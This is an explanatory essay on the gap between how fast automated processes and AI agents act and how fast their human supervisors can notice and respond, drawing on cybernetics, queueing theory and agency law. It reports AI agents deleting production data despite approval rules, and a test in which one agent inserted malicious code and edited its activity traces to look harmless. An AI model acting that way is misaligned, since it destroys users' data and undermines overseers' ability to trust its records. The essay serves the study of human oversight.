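# The timeliness gap between automated processes and the people who must respond to them

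## What the timeliness gap is

Automated processes often act on new information within seconds, while the people responsible for them find out minutes or hours later. The timeliness gap is the time between when a process can act on a piece of information and when its user can. It occurs in power grids, nuclear plants and financial markets, and more recently in companies that let AI agents operate their computer systems. These agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out. Engineers build machines to be faster than people, and the gap is usually harmless. It becomes a problem of control when a process can do damage faster than anyone can notice, understand and stop it.

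In a hypothetical example, a company lets an AI agent manage its servers. At second 0, the agent misreads a fault signal and classes 40 healthy storage volumes, the units that hold the company's data, as broken. It deletes the first volume at second 8 and another every 3 seconds, and nobody can restore them. An automatic alert pages the engineer on duty at second 60, when 18 volumes are gone. The agent deletes the last one at second 125. The engineer logs in, reads the records and understands the situation at minute 15. She stops the agent 30 seconds later, over 13 minutes after it deleted the last volume.

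The agent is the *process*, meaning software or a machine that takes in information and acts on it without waiting for a person. The engineer is the *user*, the person who relies on the process or answers for it, and who must respond to what it does. A customer with data on one of the volumes suffers from the deletion but is not a user, because they have no response to make. The timeliness gap is 15 minutes, because the agent has what it needs to act at second 0 and the engineer does not until minute 15. The gap excludes the agent's 8 seconds and the engineer's 30, which are the time each then takes to carry out the action.

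The *response window* is the time from the first sign of trouble until the harm can no longer be prevented or undone. In the example it opens at second 0 and closes at second 125, though for the first volume it closes at second 8. An engineer who understood everything the moment the page arrived would have stopped the agent at second 90 and saved 12 of the 40 volumes. The window depends heavily on what people can reverse. If the company had kept copies of its volumes for a week, the window would have lasted days, and the same 15-minute gap would have caused only a nuisance. A gap is therefore long or short only relative to the window, and the user is in time only if her whole delay fits inside it.

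Some real windows are shorter than the invented one. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an intruder moved from one computer to others on the same network in 27 seconds. No procedure that requires a person to notice, evaluate, escalate and act can be completed in that time. CrowdStrike sells defences against such intruders, and the case shows how fast an attack can be. Most attacks may be much slower.

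AI agents have deleted data on a similar timescale. In April 2026 a coding agent erased the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, and then the backups, all in nine seconds, as Farrant reported in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). *AI agents behaving badly*, from the English accountants' institute ICAEW, says the founder, Jer Crane, was monitoring the agent but could do nothing. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that another agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. PocketOS had its data back two days later, so the window for recovering the data turned out to be much longer than nine seconds. There were still only about nine seconds in which to prevent the outage of more than 30 hours that cut rental firms off from their bookings.

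The agent and the engineer in the example are each running a control loop, a repeating cycle in which a controller senses, decides and acts to keep something within bounds, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Both loops act on the same storage, but the agent completes a cycle every 3 seconds, while the engineer has not completed even one by the time the last volume disappears.

### Wiener's argument of 1960

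Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, gave the classic statement of the problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*. He set out to refute the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine that its makers did not put in, and that they can therefore interfere with its operation or change its policy whenever they like.

Wiener begins by observing that machines act more precisely and far faster than people over a limited range of tasks. A machine can therefore outdo people at a task without being more intelligent than they are, and people may not understand how it works until long after it has finished. Wiener grants that people can comprehend any machine they build "sooner or later", but he denies that they can count on doing so in less time than the machine takes to operate, or even within a given number of generations.

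Criticism of a machine's work may be correct but change nothing if it comes after the task is over. To prevent a disaster, people's understanding of the machine has to develop as fast as the machine performs. Wiener gives the example of a car that may already have hit the wall by the time the driver has sensed the danger and reacted.

People control things by observing the effects of their actions and correcting for them. As Wiener put it, "human action is a feedback action". To control a machine, then, a person needs both the power to change its course and the information that would give them a reason to consider doing so.

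Wiener compares the problem to locomotor ataxia, a neurological disorder. A patient may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand, because the muscles and tendons give no indication of the body's position or whether its present tensions will end in a fall. Wiener observes that this can be as much of a deprivation as paralysis. Similarly, someone in charge of a machine that processes incoming data faster than any person can "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

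The engineer in the example is ataxic in this way. At second 30 she has a working stop command, full authority to use it, and 32 volumes still to save, but no signal has reached her. A stop button remedies only paralysis, so it does not help someone who does not know when to press it.

Wiener adds two stories. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and is about to drown when his master returns. If he had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. In the other story, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt over a mountain of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A bottle factory is not especially fast, but news of the market reaches the owner more slowly than bottles reach the warehouse. Near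 the end of the article, Wiener says that this kind of trouble depends on relative speed and arises whenever two controllers with very different time scales act together, whichever is faster. He concludes that when a machine's action is so "fast and irrevocable" that nobody has the data to intervene before it is complete, people had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

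The article contains no measurements of human or machine delay, and it mixes the argument about time with a different worry. Wiener emphasizes programs that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the people who had programmed them. He fears that designers of such machines lose track of the steps by which the machines reach their conclusions. That fear applies only to machines that learn, or are at least too complicated to follow. The argument about time also covers simpler machines, since the car and the bottle factory learn nothing and still outpace the people in charge. It remains disputed whether lateness alone amounts to a loss of control, because people can also set limits in advance.

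### Four things it is easily confused with

*Opacity* is the condition in which a person cannot understand information, however long they study it. If the engineer can explain the deletions when she is given the agent's full records a week later, her understanding came too late, but if she still cannot explain them, the agent is opaque.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, distinguished two problems when they tried to fit a human member into a software team of AI agents. In one version of the interface, the person had an AI secretary to help with delegated work but still had to interpret the agents' own records of tasks, reviews and tests. In a later version, the secretary summarised these records and raised only what needed attention, with the evidence available on request. Four co-authors who had designed neither the system nor the interfaces tried both versions. They consistently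 found the later one easier to follow, but they were still too slow. The other agents kept working while they read and deliberated, and sometimes an agent with enough authority settled a pending question before the human had answered it. Du and colleagues call the problem that the summaries eased "representation mismatch" and the one that remained "temporal mismatch". The trial shows that a person can understand an issue and still respond too late, though four insiders are too few to show how common this is.

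The timeliness gap does not require *superior intelligence* either. The engineer would be just as late if a ten-line script, rather than the agent, were deleting a volume every 3 seconds.

An intelligent AI can also be the one that responds too late. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026) describes robot tasks that must be finished within a limited time. Human operators scored 85.4 percent on them. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored zero, in some runs because it made the right first move and then ran out of time. When the experimenters cut its computation time tenfold without speeding up the robot's movements, its score rose to 23.3 percent, and a hundredfold cut raised it to 46.1 percent. Slowness was therefore a large weakness but not the only one, since the agent still scored well below the human operators.

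*Realtime-Bench* (2026) gives a smaller example from the board game gomoku. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had ten seconds to move, and its reasoning mentioned the deadline, but it kept confirming the coordinates and answered after 12.52 seconds. A very capable system can be slower than a much less capable one. Across twelve models, timing failures accounted for 41 percent of the 2,326 failed attempts.

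*Disobedience* means that a process acts against its instructions or resists correction. Even if the agent in the example halts the instant anyone tells it to, all 40 volumes are lost, because nobody tells it in time. Wiener's broom and his bottle factory also follow their instructions exactly.

The PocketOS incident is less clear-cut. On Crane's account, the agent had a rule against destructive or irreversible commands without the user's explicit approval, but deleted the database anyway. Farrant quotes the explanation it gave when Crane asked for one, which listed the rules it had violated. The nine seconds would not have mattered if the agent had followed the approval rule, because it would have been waiting for an answer. If it had been following a mistaken order, there would have been just as little time to stop it. The case therefore shows how short a response window can be, but it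 is poor evidence that speed alone was to blame.

The timeliness gap concerns one event in one system, whereas *technology advancing faster than law* is a lag of years between inventions in general and the rules that govern them. Even if every legislature caught up tomorrow and invention then stopped for a decade, the engineer would still get the page at second 60.

Legislatures are also slow partly by design. In *Decision Time*, the philosopher Susser (2022) recounts William Scheuerman's argument that legislatures are meant to deliberate at length so that laws last and people can plan their lives around them, and that power shifts from legislatures to the executive as society speeds up. Nobody intends the engineer's 15 minutes to serve a comparable purpose. Crane complains that companies in his industry connect agents to live systems faster than they build the safety architecture. His complaint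 concerns the lag in rules and institutions, though the incident that prompted it lasted nine seconds.

Even a fully up-to-date law may fail because of the timeliness gap, since a legal duty to intervene doesn't give people the time to do it. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), meaningful oversight requires that people can monitor AI agents in real time and override them where necessary. The article finds this difficult to ensure when agents act at superhuman speed and scale, and warns that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks may not be effective.

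### Which kinds of speed matter

Calling the agent in the example "fast" is imprecise. Susser distinguishes four aspects of the speed of automated decisions: *duration*, how long it takes to reach a decision; *timing*, when the decision falls in relation to the activity it concerns; *frequency*, how often decisions occur; and *lived time*, how people experience the other three. He is writing about people subject to these decisions, such as borrowers with credit scores and people who post on social media, not people who supervise a process. The same distinctions apply to supervisors, though their relative importance changes.

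Duration is the most obvious of the four, and it matters only relative to the time the user needs. Even a slow agent that took five minutes over each deletion would delete three volumes before the engineer understood what was happening. Susser adds that some decisions come too early, before the facts needed to judge correctly exist. A post that reads like a death threat may turn out, a few messages later, to be a joke between friends about a surprise party. The agent that acts 8 seconds after a fault signal runs the same risk, since a second reading might have corrected the first. In such cases the process acts too early and the user responds too late, and a slower process would help with both.

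Timing determines whether judgment comes before an action or after it. Automated filters can block a post in the split second between the author's click and its appearance on other people's screens. A human supervisor of an automated process judges after the fact, so what the company may have thought of as control becomes a review of what has already happened. Susser describes a related effect he calls displacement, in which faster decisions at the start of a procedure can shift the burden of errors to a slow appeals process at the end. Social media companies had to build such processes after automated moderation made a great many mistakes. An appeal is some use to the author of a deleted post, because the company can put the post back, but not to the owner of a storage volume that nobody can restore.

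In the example, the frequency of the deletions does more damage than the duration of each one. If there had been a single wrong deletion, however quick, the company would have lost one volume. At one deletion every 3 seconds, it loses 20 more with each minute of delay, until there are none left. Frequency also weakens human review when there is no emergency. If a process sends a person a decision every 3 seconds and the person needs a minute for each, the backlog grows by 19 decisions a minute. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation". Reviewers come to trust the output too readily (automation bias), and repeated requests for approval tire them until they approve by reflex. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails. An organisation may therefore have a person assigned to every decision but effectively no human review.

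Lived time is the hardest of the four to pin down, and Susser only speculates about it. One suggestion of his that bears on supervision is that some decisions happen too fast for people to perceive, which makes them hard to contest. The timeliness gap is a length of clock time, so it would be 15 minutes whatever the engineer felt. But her experience of the incident begins at second 60, when 18 volumes are already gone, and for most of the next 15 minutes she believes the incident is still going on.

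## Why the process learns first and the user learns late

A process usually receives information where it arises, in a form it can act on immediately. The same information reaches the user by a longer path. Something has to select and send it, it may wait behind other messages, and the user then has to notice, read and understand it and decide how to respond. Sending is normally the shortest of these steps. Most of the delay comes from queues, filters that people installed on purpose, and the limits of human attention and reading.

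### One reading on two paths

Suppose a wholesaler keeps vaccines in a cold store that has to stay below 8 °C. At two in the morning the compressor fails, and the temperature rises to 8.1 °C. A controller checks the thermometer every second, so within a second it has compared the reading with the limit and started a backup compressor. The controller is quick partly because its designers did the slow part of the decision months earlier, when they settled what such a reading means and what should follow.

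The night manager takes longer to find out and respond. Staff open the cold store many times a day, warming the air for a few minutes each time, so the designers set the alarm to go off only after the temperature has stayed above the limit for five minutes. The message then crosses the network and appears on the manager's screen with any others. She has to notice it, read it, work out whether the backup compressor is coping, and decide whether to send someone.

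The five-minute wait is a filter, one of several operations that automation can perform on raw data before a person sees it. The U.S. National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists others, such as directing information only to the people for whom it seems relevant, or combining the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft into an estimate of the time until they meet. These operations save the user effort and keep her from being overwhelmed by readings, but they also mean that she sees less than the process does, and often sees it later.

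Some lateness comes from the order of events that designers chose, so faster messages would not fix it. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation by MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level 5 the computer acts only if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object. At level 7 it acts first and then always informs the person. At level 8 it informs them only if they ask, and at level 9 only if the computer "decides to". The cold store's controller works at level 7 at best, so even if the manager could read messages instantly, she would learn of the backup compressor only after it started.

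### How long each step takes

Messages travel quickly on earth. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a survey of research on how fresh data is when it arrives, puts the round trip across a continent at about 40 milliseconds, or about 20 milliseconds each way.

Psychologists measure the next step, noticing, as simple reaction time, the least time a person needs to respond to a signal. In a typical test, the subject watches a screen and presses a button when something appears. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) report in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* that Francis Galton recorded times below 190 milliseconds for young subjects in the nineteenth century. They attribute the longer times in recent studies partly to delays in the computers that take the measurements. *Diurnal Variation in Visual Simple Reaction Time between and within Genders* gives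 a range of 231 to 397 milliseconds for earlier studies. All these subjects were expecting the signal and had only one response to make, so the figures are a lower limit. A manager who is on the phone or in another room may take minutes to notice an alarm.

Many studies have measured how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car. Take-over time runs from an alert or a visible hazard to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Take-over time averaged 2.72 seconds overall, and the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown to the handover, so they had little reason to hurry.

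Drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds to respond in the most urgent situations and 3.95 in the least urgent, which suggests that slow responses partly reflect a lack of motivation rather than of ability. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average. Drivers who had already taken over once were a second faster the next time. Alerts also shortened response times, though estimates of how much vary. Zhang and colleagues found an average saving of 0.58 seconds, whereas *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports a reduction of 64.7 percent.

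Most people who supervise a process will need longer to respond than these drivers. A driver sits at the controls, facing the hazard, and has usually practised braking and steering for years. The measured time also ends at the driver's first intervention, even if it was the wrong one. Averages can also mislead designers, because drivers' times varied more in conditions where the average was longer. A response window that suits the average driver may be far too short for the slower ones.

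Once the user has noticed a message, she has to read it. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute. At that speed, a 120-word alert takes about 30 seconds to read, and the agent in the storage example would delete ten volumes in that time. An alert full of error codes probably takes longer to read than ordinary prose of the same length.

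Understanding and weighing vary too much from case to case to have a comparable average. If the cold store manager needs two minutes for them and is watching a screen with no other messages, the two paths compare as follows.

| Step | Controller | Night manager |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting | None | 5 minutes |
| Sending | Almost none | 0.02 seconds |
| Queueing | None | None in this case |
| Noticing | Up to 1 second | 0.4 seconds |
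| Reading | None | 30 seconds |
| Understanding and weighing | Settled in advance | 2 minutes |

The manager is ready to act after about seven and a half minutes, and the controller after a second at most. Doubling the speed of the network would save her a hundredth of a second, and halving the length of the alert would save 15 seconds. Cutting the alarm's wait from five minutes to one would save four minutes, but she would get a false alarm whenever a delivery kept the door open for long. If enough false alarms made her stop checking the screen promptly, she could end up responding later than she does with the five-minute wait.

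### An agent writes faster than its user reads

With an AI agent, reading can take longer than all the other steps together, because the agent produces text as well as actions. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a common rule of thumb for English is three-quarters of a word per token. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), an August announcement by the chip company Cerebras, gives a speed of up to 750 tokens per second for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its fastest mode. That is about 33,750 words per minute, or 142 times Brysbaert's average reading speed, so the user would need nearly two and a half hours to read what the model can write in one minute.

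Many capable models are much slower than that but still write far faster than people read. Er describes the fast mode as 11 times faster than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which would put Fable 5 at about 68 tokens per second, or 13 times reading speed. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* gives 78.1 tokens per second for the Chinese company DeepSeek's flagship model, or about 15 times reading speed.

An agent that writes at 15 times reading speed for an hour without a break leaves its user with almost 15 hours of reading. In practice, agents often pause while other programs finish, and much of what they write is code or intermediate reasoning that nobody needs to read in full. But one person may be responsible for many agents, and a dozen agents writing at this speed together write 180 times faster than that person reads.

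The usual remedy is a summary. A user needs 84 minutes to read a 20,000-word record but only 50 seconds to read a 200-word summary. But if the agent writes the summary, it selects what the user learns about its work. She can check that selection only by reading the record, which takes the time the summary was meant to save.

### How designers moved fast decisions to the machine

People build processes that act without waiting for them partly because direct control from a distance works badly. Engineers studied this in the 1960s with remote manipulators, mechanical arms that copy the movements of an operator's hand somewhere else. The first ones handled radioactive material behind a protective wall, and the operator saw the result of each movement at once. Space exploration added a delay. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) reports that a signal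 took five to six seconds to travel from the earth to the moon and back by relay satellite, so an operator on earth would wait that long to see an arm on the moon respond.

People can work with such a delay, though some had assumed it would make the work impossible. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, timed a simple task and found that, in certain circumstances, they could predict how long it would take with a delay from measurements that did not depend on the delay. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators spontaneously adopted a strategy he called "move-and-wait". They made a movement without feedback, stopped until the picture caught up, and then made the next movement based on what they saw.

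Black tested the strategy on a more elaborate arm that could move and turn like a human one. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg, while watching the arm on a television. To create the delay, Black ran a single videotape through two recorders 26.25 inches apart, so that the second played each picture 3.5 seconds after the first had recorded it. Nobody had told the students how to cope with the delay, but all three adopted move-and-wait.

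The time the students needed rose linearly with the number of waits. A task takes about as long as it would without a delay, plus one delay for every wait, so eight waits of 3.5 seconds add 28 seconds. Precise work slowed down the most, because aligning a peg with a hole takes many small movements and each one needs its own wait. The students also found it hard to hold the control still for 3.5 seconds, since even breathing moved it.

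Move-and-wait keeps the operator in control only if nothing important happens during the wait. A wooden block stays where it is for 3.5 seconds, but a patient's tissue or a falling object may move. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study related to remote surgery, tested delays of up to 2.5 seconds. Participants used the same strategy in early trials, until the experimenters suppressed it with a time limit and a set pace. The engineer in the storage example can't safely wait either, because the agent keeps deleting volumes while she waits for information.

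The solution was to stop sending every movement from a distance. Under supervisory control, a person sets goals and limits while a machine on the spot senses, decides and acts in the short term. McCandlish (1966), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, tested an early version at MIT under Sheridan's supervision. The operator used a pair of jaws on a computer screen to pick up a block and place it in a narrow hole. The operator could steer the jaws directly or call up one of three automatic routines: one gripped and lifted the block, one searched for the hole, and one lowered the block and let go. The routines relied on simulated touch sensors in the jaws, so they did not have to wait for a picture to reach the operator and an instruction to come back. McCandlish concluded that supervisory control had some advantages when the task was hard for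 a person to control directly. The experiment was small, and its main subjects were three of his friends.

Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* credits Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) with showing that supervisory control, which hands fast decisions to the machine, also helps when there is no transmission delay. A person may be too slow to stop a robot arm from colliding with something or dropping what it holds, while a controller in the arm can react in time. Supervisory control also saves attention, so one person can supervise many machines. Traders also automate decisions so that they can act before their competitors. Designers can choose how much to hand over. Sheridan's 1993 review of 30 years of this research, *Space teleoperation through time delay*, describes options ranging from an arm that adjusts how stiffly it pushes on contact to much more extensive automation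 at the remote site.

Handing fast decisions to the machine also changes what the person sees. Black's students had a continuous picture that was always 3.5 seconds old. In Sheridan's description, a supervisor receives reports on what the machine has done and what difficulties it has met, and can request raw sensor data. This spares her from following every movement, as intended, but between reports she may know nothing about what the machine is doing. The timeliness gap is therefore partly a by-product of a good solution to an earlier problem of delay.

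### Why more reports can make the picture older

Giving more reports to a supervisor who learns things late helps up to a point and then makes the delay worse. The reason involves the age of information, which is the time since the newest report she has read was produced. While she works on the next report, this age grows by one minute every minute. When she finishes, it drops to the age of the report she has just read, which is above zero because that report had to wait for her.

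Kaul, Yates and Gruteser (2012), in *Real-time status*, calculated the average age for one of the simplest queues, which engineers call M/M/1. Reports arrive at random times, a single reviewer takes them in order of arrival, and the time she needs for each varies randomly around an average. Let μ be her reviewing rate, the number of reports she could finish per hour if she never ran out of them. Let ρ be the load, the rate at which reports arrive divided by μ. The formula, which Yates and colleagues also give in their survey, is

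average age = (1/μ) × (1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ)).

The factor 1/μ is the average time for one review. Inside the brackets, the 1 stands for the review itself. The term 1/ρ stands for the interval between reports and is large when reports are rare. The last term stands for congestion, which is tiny at low loads but grows without limit as ρ approaches 1, where reports arrive as fast as the reviewer can read them.

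If a reviewer averages 3 minutes per report, μ is 20 per hour. The table shows how old her information is at different loads, and how long each report takes from arrival to the end of its review.

| Reports per hour | Load | Average delay of a report | Average age of her picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 3.3 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 10.5 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes | 16 minutes |
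| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 19.8 | 99% | 5 hours | 5 hours |

With 2 reports an hour she reads each one promptly, but her picture is old because so few arrive. With 19 she is almost always reading, and everything she reads is about an hour old. She gets through nearly twice as many reports as at half load, so she looks more productive, but her picture is almost six times as old. Kaul and colleagues stress that the best rate for freshness differs from both the rate that gets the most reports through and the rate that gives each report the shortest delay. It corresponds to a load of about 53 percent, which leaves her idle 47 percent of the time. An employer who sees her idle that often may well send her more reports.

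The model is simpler than a real office. Much of the congestion in the model comes from irregularity, since reports sometimes arrive in clusters and some take far longer than 3 minutes to review. If every review took exactly 3 minutes, the average age at 95 percent load would be about 32 minutes, roughly half the model's figure, according to another formula in the survey. Real reviewers may also skim reports or approve them without checking, which shortens the queue but means they take in less of each report.

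The order of reading matters even more than the regularity. If the reviewer finishes her current report, then takes the newest one waiting and throws the older ones away, her information at 95 percent load is just over 7 minutes old on average, instead of 60, although she leaves about a third of the reports unread. If she instead requests a fresh report whenever she finishes one, and it arrives at once, the average is 6 minutes. Both methods suit reports that replace each other, such as successive temperatures in the cold store, but not reports on separate events. If each report is a request to approve a different payment, she cannot learn from the newest one what was in those she threw away.

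The problem also spreads from one process to another when they share a reviewer. In *Real-Time Status Updating*, Yates and Kaul studied several sources that send reports through a single first-come, first-served queue, much as several agents might report to one person. They found that each source has a best reporting rate, given the traffic from the others. An agent that reports every trivial step makes the reviewer's information about the other agents more out of date, even if those agents report at a sensible rate.

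### When the user learns first

The process gets information before the user only when that information goes directly to its sensors or files. If a customer phones the vaccine wholesaler's sales manager to say that her clinic is closing next month, the manager knows at once, but an agent that orders stock will keep buying for the clinic until someone enters the news into the system.

Being physically present can give a person a similar lead. A technician in a cold store may hear a compressor bearing grinding days before it fails, while the controller, which has only a thermometer, will detect nothing until the air warms. The National Research Council mentions a construction worker whose mechanical digger cut the power to the New York centre that guides aircraft near the city's airports, and argues that no analyst would have included such an event in a reliability forecast. The example also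 suggests how a person can learn of a problem first, since anyone standing beside the digger could have seen the cause, while equipment inside the centre could at most detect the loss of power.

People often know about a plan before any software does. If a company's directors agree on Friday to leave a warehouse and write the decision down on Monday, software that schedules deliveries will follow the old plan all weekend. Air traffic controllers, pilots and airline dispatchers similarly settle many things by talking to each other, and the National Research Council counted their skill in negotiation among the human strengths that automation should preserve. Machines have become far better at solving problems since its reports came out in the 1990s, but even a very capable agent cannot take account of a conversation that nobody has recorded or told it about. Automatic transcripts of calls and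 meetings would let software learn of some plans sooner, with some loss of privacy.

A user can be ahead of the process on one fact and behind it on another at the same time. When the sales manager hangs up, she knows the clinic is closing but not that the agent ordered another month of vaccines for it during the call.

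## Late information as an information asymmetry

The sales manager knows that the clinic is closing, and the ordering agent has a record of an order she has not heard about. Economists call it an information asymmetry when one party knows something relevant that the other does not. Asymmetries cause particular trouble when one party acts on behalf of the other, as a doctor does for a patient. Economists call the first party the *agent* and the second the *principal*. A user is a principal and her process is her agent, whether it is a language model or a thermostat.

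Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, divided principal-agent problems into two kinds. With *hidden action*, the principal sees the result but not what the agent did. Chance also affects the result, so a patient who recovers slowly cannot tell whether her doctor was careless. With *hidden information*, the agent acts on something that the principal has not observed, so the principal may see the action and still not know whether it was the right one. Arrow's example is a planner in a socialist economy who sees what each factory produces but not what it could produce. The factories may hide their full capacity because lower targets make their work easier.

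The engineer in the storage example faces both problems in turn. Until the page arrives at second 60, the deletions are a hidden action. After that she can see that volumes are disappearing, but the reason remains hidden information until minute 15.

Common law has long had rules for agents who know more than their principals, and Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, examines how well those rules suit AI. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American law, an agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that she would want or that bear on the agent's duties. Kolt finds this hard to apply to AI agents because it is unclear what such an agent "knows" or "should know". The passage Kolt quotes also sets no deadline, so an agent that deleted the last volume at second 125 might satisfy it by sending a full and honest report at second 126.

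The law recognises that a principal may be out of reach. Agents generally need the principal's consent to hand their work to subagents, but not in an emergency when they cannot communicate with her and must act to protect her interests. Kolt suggests this rule could perhaps extend to AI agents. A principal who needs 15 minutes to respond is out of reach for nearly every action of a process that acts every 3 seconds, so an exception meant for emergencies could apply most of the time.

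### An asymmetry that ends by itself

Many of Arrow's information asymmetries last a long time. A patient may never find out how diligent her doctor was, and a factory's managers can conceal its capacity for decades. But the engineer's ignorance lasts 15 minutes, and it ends without anyone having to give the agent an incentive to be candid.

The economist Hirshleifer (1971) distinguished foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is early knowledge of something that will "in due time, be evident to all", such as next week's weather. Discovery is finding something that stays hidden until people look for it, such as the properties of a material. Hirshleifer was writing about future events, whereas an automated process usually gets early information about events that have already happened. But the process's advantage is of the same kind as foreknowledge, because it consists only in having the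 information sooner.

The asymmetry ends by itself only if the news reaches someone. If nobody ever opens the agent's records, a delay that should have lasted minutes becomes permanent, and the agent's work is an ordinary hidden action.

A temporary information asymmetry causes harm when the action is complete before the person learns about it. The cold store manager finds out after about seven and a half minutes that a backup compressor has started, and she can still switch it off if she thinks it should not have started. By minute 15 the engineer understands her agent's behaviour just as well, but the agent's action is already complete, so she cannot stop it.

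Most remedies for principal-agent problems also come after the action. Principals pay by results, dismiss bad agents or sue them, and human agents behave better beforehand because they expect this. Kolt doubts that these methods will work on AI agents, because they do not by default value money or freedom. Monitoring identifies problems but does not prevent them. If the agent does not anticipate any consequences, what the user learns after an action can improve only the next one.

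### The event, the inference and the action

A user can learn late of three things: the event that prompted the action, the inference that the process drew from the event, and the action itself. In the storage example, these are the fault signal, the classification of 40 healthy volumes as broken, and the deletions. People often learn of them in reverse order, because missing volumes set off an alarm, whereas a fault signal may be one line among thousands in a log and an inference can be seen only if the process records it.

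Someone who sees an action before its cause cannot tell whether it was justified or a mistake. For example, an engineer who sees on screen that an agent is deleting 18 volumes does not know whether it is doing its job by removing broken ones or destroying the company's data by removing healthy ones.

She can still make a reasonable decision if she knows roughly how often such a run of deletions is a mistake. Suppose that one run in 20 is, that each healthy volume is worth $10,000, and that halting a justified run costs $5,000 because broken volumes stay in service. If she decides to stop the agent as soon as the page arrives, the stop takes effect at second 90 and saves 12 volumes if the run is a mistake. The two sides of the decision are

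expected saving = 1/20 × 12 × $10,000 = $6,000

expected cost = 19/20 × $5,000 = $4,750.

She should therefore stop the agent, even though it is probably right. But the longer she takes to decide, the less she can save. If she decides at second 68 or later, she can save at most nine volumes, worth an expected $4,500, and stopping the agent without further evidence no longer pays. That leaves her eight seconds to look for the cause, enough to read about 30 words at the average adult speed.

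The calculation also depends on an error rate that the user may not know. Kolt points out that people tend to know little about an AI agent's abilities before they deploy it, especially for a new kind of task. In its first week with the storage agent, a company cannot tell whether the agent makes a mistake in one run in 20 or one in 2,000. If the rate is one in 2,000, the company should let the agent run without intervening.

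When an explanation arrives, it may come from the process itself. The engineer can check the event and the action against the storage system's own fault log and list of volumes, but the inference took place inside the agent. This hardly matters with a simple controller, because anyone with the temperature reading and the rule can work out what it concluded. A language model follows no written rule that she could apply this way, so she has to rely largely on what it recorded at the time or what it writes when she asks, as PocketOS's founder did after losing his database.

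In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the economist Brunnermeier (2026) warns against taking AI agents' explanations of themselves at face value. He calls them "cheap talk", the economists' term for statements that cost the speaker nothing and that nothing forces to be true. A model's step-by-step reasoning can expose errors and assumptions, but it is also an output of the model, so people have to test whether it matches the computation that produced the answer.

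Brunnermeier also describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and edited the traces of its earlier activity to make them look harmless. The testers had turned off the provider's safeguards against hacking, so the figures do not describe ordinary use, but the case shows that a process can alter the record before a late user reads it. Unlike someone who watched the events as they happened, a late user has no memory of them to check the record against.

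### Loyal processes, unread data and rival processes

Principal-agent theory usually starts from a conflict of interest. Effort burdens the agent and benefits the principal, so the agent is tempted to do too little. If a process pursues exactly the user's goals, this conflict disappears, and lateness might seem harmless.

That would follow if the process also made no mistakes. Arrow notes that the theory assumes both parties make the best decisions they can within their constraints. A perfectly loyal agent of that kind would use its early information just as the principal would have, so its head start would only help. The agent in the storage example is loyal, in that it is trying to protect the company's data, but it misreads a signal. Kolt argues that AI agents often fail in this way, through lack of competence rather than bad motives, and that incentives therefore address the wrong problem.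 A process can also do harm without any error in reasoning if the user knows something it does not, as when the wholesaler's agent ordered vaccines for the clinic, which was the right decision on the information it had.

Automated processes may rarely serve their users' interests exactly. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, describe "shadow principals", such as developers, platforms and advertisers, whose interests an AI agent may serve alongside those of its user. For example, an agent might book a slightly worse hotel because the hotel's owner pays the agent's developer. The user could read the booking a second later and still not learn whose interests it served, so the information asymmetry would not end by itself.

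A user may also receive all the data immediately but be unable to read it in time. Suppose an agent displays its full record on her screen as it works, writing 15 times faster than she reads. The agent has withheld nothing and may well have met the legal duty to inform her, but after an hour she has read only what it wrote in the first four minutes. Jorgensen, Li and Melumad's *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness* distinguishes investors with better access to information from those better at processing it. This user has full access but cannot process the record fast enough. She is still late, because the timeliness gap lasts until she can act on the information.

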